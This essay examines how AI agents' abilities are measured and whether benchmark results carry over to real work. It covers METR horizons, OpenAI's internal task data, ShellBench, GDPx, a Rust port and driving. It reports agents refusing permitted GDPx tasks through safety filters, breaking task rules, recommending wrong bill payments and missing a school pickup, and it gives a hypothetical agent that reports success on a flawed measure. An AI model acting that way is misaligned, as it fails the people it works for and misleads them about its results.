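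Real assignments can be harder than METR's original tasks even when a model's success is fairly clear. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents at the company completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October.

### Measuring progress in money

Some work, such as making a program faster, has no finishing point at which an agent passes or fails. In July 2026, METR proposed measuring such work by cost. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, an agent's *expenditure horizon* is the budget at which it achieves the same improvement as people do for the same money. The agent is better value than people only below that budget.

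METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Between May 2024 and early 2026, volunteers cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR used interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates to calculate that each further 1% gain took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. Contributors spent most of that time on ideas that failed.

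Six AI models then started from an advanced version of the program, with up to $10,000 each to spend on a run. Their estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The competition's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable in principle, although many were not very original.

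Unlike a time horizon, this test counts the cost of an agent's failed experiments. But it covers one highly optimised program, and METR stresses that the cost of human work is very uncertain. If each 1% had cost people $5,000 instead of $2,500, the agents would have looked considerably better value.

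## Do the test results carry over to real work?

In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed on their own 46% of research assignments that would take a person two to four hours (section 9), double the estimated 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour assignments, OpenAI reported a rise from 13% to 35%. These were jobs that OpenAI's researchers wanted done, whereas METR bases its time horizon on tasks it selected for testing.

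It's harder to judge success when nobody designed the task as a test. In September, OpenAI described an earlier version of its method, in which an AI classifier looked for evidence of how each task turned out. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have taken and left out those with an uncertain outcome. If agents clearly succeeded on 46 tasks, clearly failed on 54 and had uncertain results on another 50, leaving out the uncertain ones would give a success rate of 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 31% to 64%.

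The September report also counted tasks as successes when a person had stepped in. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one intervention.

Success depends heavily on the kind of work. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) adds two figures from the November report to the three in OpenAI's own introduction:

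| Kind of work | Success rate without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for running models and serving them to users | 25% |

The overall rate can therefore rise without any improvement in the agents. Suppose researchers give agents one monitoring task for every four tasks of writing code to serve models. At the rates above, the agents would succeed 36% of the time. If the researchers switched to equal numbers, the rate would rise to 52%. OpenAI warned that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of its reported gain, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Such changes could also hide some improvement, because the September report found that researchers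 were delegating longer and higher-level tasks over time.

OpenAI sells coding agents and produced all these figures itself. But a company that only wanted to advertise would probably not publish a 25% success rate for writing an important kind of code.

An agent that fails half the time can still save time. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and checking an agent's attempt takes 20 minutes. If the agent succeeds 46% of the time and the researcher redoes every failure from scratch, the average time falls from 180 minutes to 117. The saving disappears if the researcher misses a serious error. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* describes agents' work that looked finished but needed substantial correction.

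OpenAI's researchers evidently find the agents worth using. In one internal poll, 27 of 28 preferred the company's latest model to a mid-career human engineer using a 2024 model, Infobae reports. But people still supplied most of the main research ideas. The researchers who worked on GPT-6 Astra's initial training credited people with every idea they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some researchers had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited Codex with key insights.

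### Do benchmarks exaggerate what agents can do?

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses company data to argue that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what agents can do at work. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for impossible or ambiguous requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

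Naam compares these figures with a projection from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Among the models METR tested, the 80% horizon roughly doubled with every five-point increase in the index. Extending that pattern to newer models gives horizons of about nine hours, 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure, and about six hours, 41 times as long as Google's.

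The best reply is that the two sets of task times aren't equivalent. METR's times describe a generally skilled programmer, and Naam accepts that a specialist in the field might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's and Google's times describe specialists who already know the company's code, a tenfold correction still leaves gaps of about three and four times. Part of the remaining gap may come from the projection. The longest 80% horizon on METR's chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is 15 times OpenAI's figure, so the same correction would nearly close the gap. However, tenfold is the largest correction in the range, and the figures describe different models.

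Naam also argues that real ability is growing much more slowly than benchmarks suggest. This depends on which success rate one chooses. OpenAI's March and October figures are enough for a rough version of the logistic curve from section 9, taking three and six hours as typical lengths for its two groups of tasks:

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
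| 50% | 54 minutes | 2 hours 21 minutes | About 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 17 minutes | About 19 months |

Two points determine each curve, and the 80% horizons lie far outside the range of the data, so these numbers are only illustrative. Still, the October estimate of 17 minutes is close to Naam's 16. Progress can therefore look fast at 50% success and slow at 80% in the same data. One possible reason is that agents have become much better at long assignments but still fail a persistent share of short ones, perhaps because the request was unclear or the agents lacked some information.

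Naam is right that a 12-hour benchmark horizon doesn't mean an agent can do half of the 12-hour jobs in an office. His evidence for slow growth is weaker, because it depends on the stricter 80% success rate and covers only a few months. But the 80% figure may be more useful to someone who needs reliable help now.

### Why people still write their own emails

When the best agents had a horizon of about an hour, Epoch AI similarly asked why billions of people still write emails, most of which take far less than an hour to write. It gave three main reasons.

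First, ability varies greatly between fields. METR's original tasks mostly involved software, and even all the work that people can do remotely makes up only about 35% of tasks in the US economy. Computers in the early 1990s couldn't have managed an office for ten minutes, but a time horizon based on chess would have put them at hours or days of human work.

The second reason is that many jobs need a success rate of 95% or more, rather than 50%. People also fail, so the fair comparison is with them. In METR's original study, the people it timed completed nearly all the four-second tasks but only about half of the one-hour tasks. Some lacked the right expertise, and others gave up because the payment scheme rewarded moving on quickly. An employee who knows the job and has to finish it would probably do better.

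The third reason is that real tasks come bundled with other tasks. A language model can write a polite reply to a job offer in seconds, but the right reply depends on whether the candidate wants the job, when she is free to talk, and what she told the same employer last month. Some of that information may exist only in her head. Lee adds that people's goals can change during a project, and that they may disagree about whether the finished work is good.

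Bundling also explains why automating every one-second task would not automate the economy. Someone would still have to divide larger jobs into those tasks, give each task the information it needs, and find which one caused a failure.

Developers can build some of the missing knowledge into the harness, but only for jobs they have foreseen. Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* (2026) describes MacAgentBench, a set of 676 tasks across 25 Mac applications. One task is to find a software version number in one program and create a reminder in another. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 73.7% of the tasks at the first attempt in a harness called OpenClaw, but 39.2% with only screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard.

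Most of OpenClaw's advantage came from ready-made instructions for common chores. It scored 89.4% with Claude on tasks those instructions covered. On other tasks, most models did worse in OpenClaw than with the plain screen controls.

MacAgentBench also tested consistency. The best setup solved 85.2% of the tasks at least once in four attempts, but only 58.6% all four times. It failed 14.8% of the tasks on every attempt. If every task had been equally hard for it, a setup that solved 58.6% of tasks four times in a row would almost never have failed one four times. A user could therefore rely on the agent for some chores but not others, and would first have to find out which.

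### Personal errands and professional assignments

ShellBench tests agents on personal errands in a deliberately untidy setting. The agent has to deal with emails, calendars, spreadsheets, receipts and chats, some of them out of date, as well as phishing messages. The benchmark draws on more than ten million anonymised interactions between people and agents, and runs each task three times under identical conditions.

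The most advanced agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta failed more than a third of their attempts, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, which relays a TechCrunch report. GPT-6 Astra came first, but it completed fewer than half of the tasks in all three runs.

Some agents got the main result right and still did something harmful. Of all attempts, 15.7% broke at least one safety requirement, as did about 10% of those that were otherwise correct. On one task, agents recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3% of attempts. On another, they overlooked the need to collect a child from school in 79.5%. A person reading the agent's final message might not notice either mistake, since a calendar can look well organised even when the school pickup is missing.

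These results also depend on the harness. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% in a harness called Pi and 38.1% in Claude Code. Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 in Pi but lost to it in Claude Code, so a small difference between two models on ShellBench is weak evidence that one is better. The model still usually mattered more than the harness.

The researchers who built ShellBench work at the University of California, Berkeley, and at four other organisations: Red Hat, Hugging Face, Parsewave and the OpenClaw Foundation. The OpenClaw Foundation shares its name with one of the harnesses available for such errands, so it has an interest in how people compare them. The researchers did not test the companies' finished consumer products, which may have better safeguards or better access to a user's information.

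GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis released on 2 November 2026, covers professional work in 11 fields, including chip design, biology, trading, software, finance and law. In its finance example, a fund buys about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the agent must find the relevant facts among some 2,000 files (Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes the case). Models could work for up to eight hours on each task, where possible in their own developer's harness. The leading results, from Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, were:

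| Model | Average score | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12.0% | $51.41 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10.9% | $16.29 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% | $53.99 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 9.0% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 8.5% | – |

Opus 5.5's 12% is an average score, not the share of tasks it finished. Menow's *Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT* explains that some fields use pass-or-fail marks while others give partial credit, and that the score averages three attempts and weights every field equally. Every model scored zero in law, and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance, so Opus 5.5 must have averaged nearly 15% in the other nine fields. The eight hours are a limit on how long the agent can run, so they can't be compared directly with a time horizon.

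Safety filters can lower a model's score because a refused task counts as a failure even if the model could have done it. SemiAnalysis found that filters lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and Astra, and that Astra would come first without the three affected fields (cybersecurity, biology and alignment). But the models also had trouble following instructions, breaking at least one of the task's rules in 196 of 200 cybersecurity trials.

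Fourteen start-ups that sell training data to AI companies wrote GDPx's tasks. They have a commercial reason to find work that current models do badly, because developers may pay for data that helps models improve at it. SemiAnalysis also chose fields where it expected AI to earn the most money and left out others, such as government and insurance. GDPx is therefore good evidence that agents can't yet do some valuable work, but it doesn't measure how much of the economy's work they can do.

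SemiAnalysis wants GDPx to replace an earlier test, GDPval, which OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) introduced. GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, based on real work products such as legal briefs and nursing care plans. Each task comes with its files and background, and the model must produce a finished document. SemiAnalysis objects that finding this background is a large part of most jobs. A model could do very well on GDPval and still fail the snack-company task because it never opened the right file.

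### A software port and two research projects

Agents can complete much larger jobs when they have a good way to check their work. In one case, they rewrote Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, in the programming language Rust while keeping its behaviour the same. This took 11 days under one engineer's supervision.

That goal was unusually clear, because the agents could consult the old program whenever they were unsure what a piece of the new one should do. Bun also had a suite of tests. If the old version returned an error message for a malformed web address and the new version crashed, a test of that case would reveal the fault within seconds, and the agents could fix it before building on the faulty code. Frequent checks of this kind keep errors from accumulating, as the calculation in section 3 showed. A port is also easy to divide, since agents can do much of it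 file by file.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents a job with no such target. The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, worked on the research questions behind two unpublished machine learning papers. They did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly, so the failure doesn't seem specific to one model.

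Tests can show that an experiment's code runs correctly, but not that the experiment answers the question. Suppose a researcher asks whether a training method makes models more honest. An agent could write correct code that counts how often each model answers "I don't know", find a large increase, and report success. But a model might say this more often because it now says it even to questions it can answer, and no software test would catch the mistake. Someone has to notice that the measure is wrong, preferably before the agent does much work with it.

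Two rejected projects can't establish how often agents fail at research, and they differed from the port in many ways besides lacking a test suite. Checkable code isn't always enough, either. OpenAI's agents did worst at writing code for running and serving models, even though engineers can test that code too. Bun's old version also specified the port's result in great detail, and most new software has no comparable specification.

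### Driving as a multi-step task

A self-driving car performs a multi-step task in the physical world, where it can't undo a mistake, so it replans many times a second. Each time, it uses its sensors to locate nearby vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, predicts where each might go over the next few seconds, and plans its own path for that time. It follows only the beginning of this path before replacing it with a new one.

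If the car predicts that a cyclist will go straight but she turns left, the next cycle starts from her new position. At ten cycles a second, a 20-minute trip takes 12,000 cycles, but the car never has to predict traffic 20 minutes ahead. The passenger chooses the destination, and ordinary navigation software can plan the route. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in the next few seconds, whereas the effects of a decision in running a company may take months to appear.

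Driving requires much higher reliability than most office work, and Epoch AI uses autonomous vehicles as its classic example of this. A car that completed only half its trips safely would be unusable. If one cycle in a million caused a crash, the car would crash on about one 20-minute trip in 84, compared with about one in 830,000 if one cycle in ten billion did.

Such rare failures are hard to measure. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles driven. A self-driving fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its true rate was below one per 100 million. Less serious crashes are much more common, so they provide evidence sooner. A comparison with human drivers is fair only if both drove on similar roads in similar conditions.

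Driverless taxi services also keep people available to help remotely. A car that can't tell whether a police officer is waving it through a junction can stop and ask for help. Stopping is often safe, though not on a level crossing or in front of an ambulance. An office agent could also pause before paying a bill, and would usually have more time to wait for an answer. But it can ask for help only if it recognises the problem, and ShellBench's agents often recommended the wrong payment.
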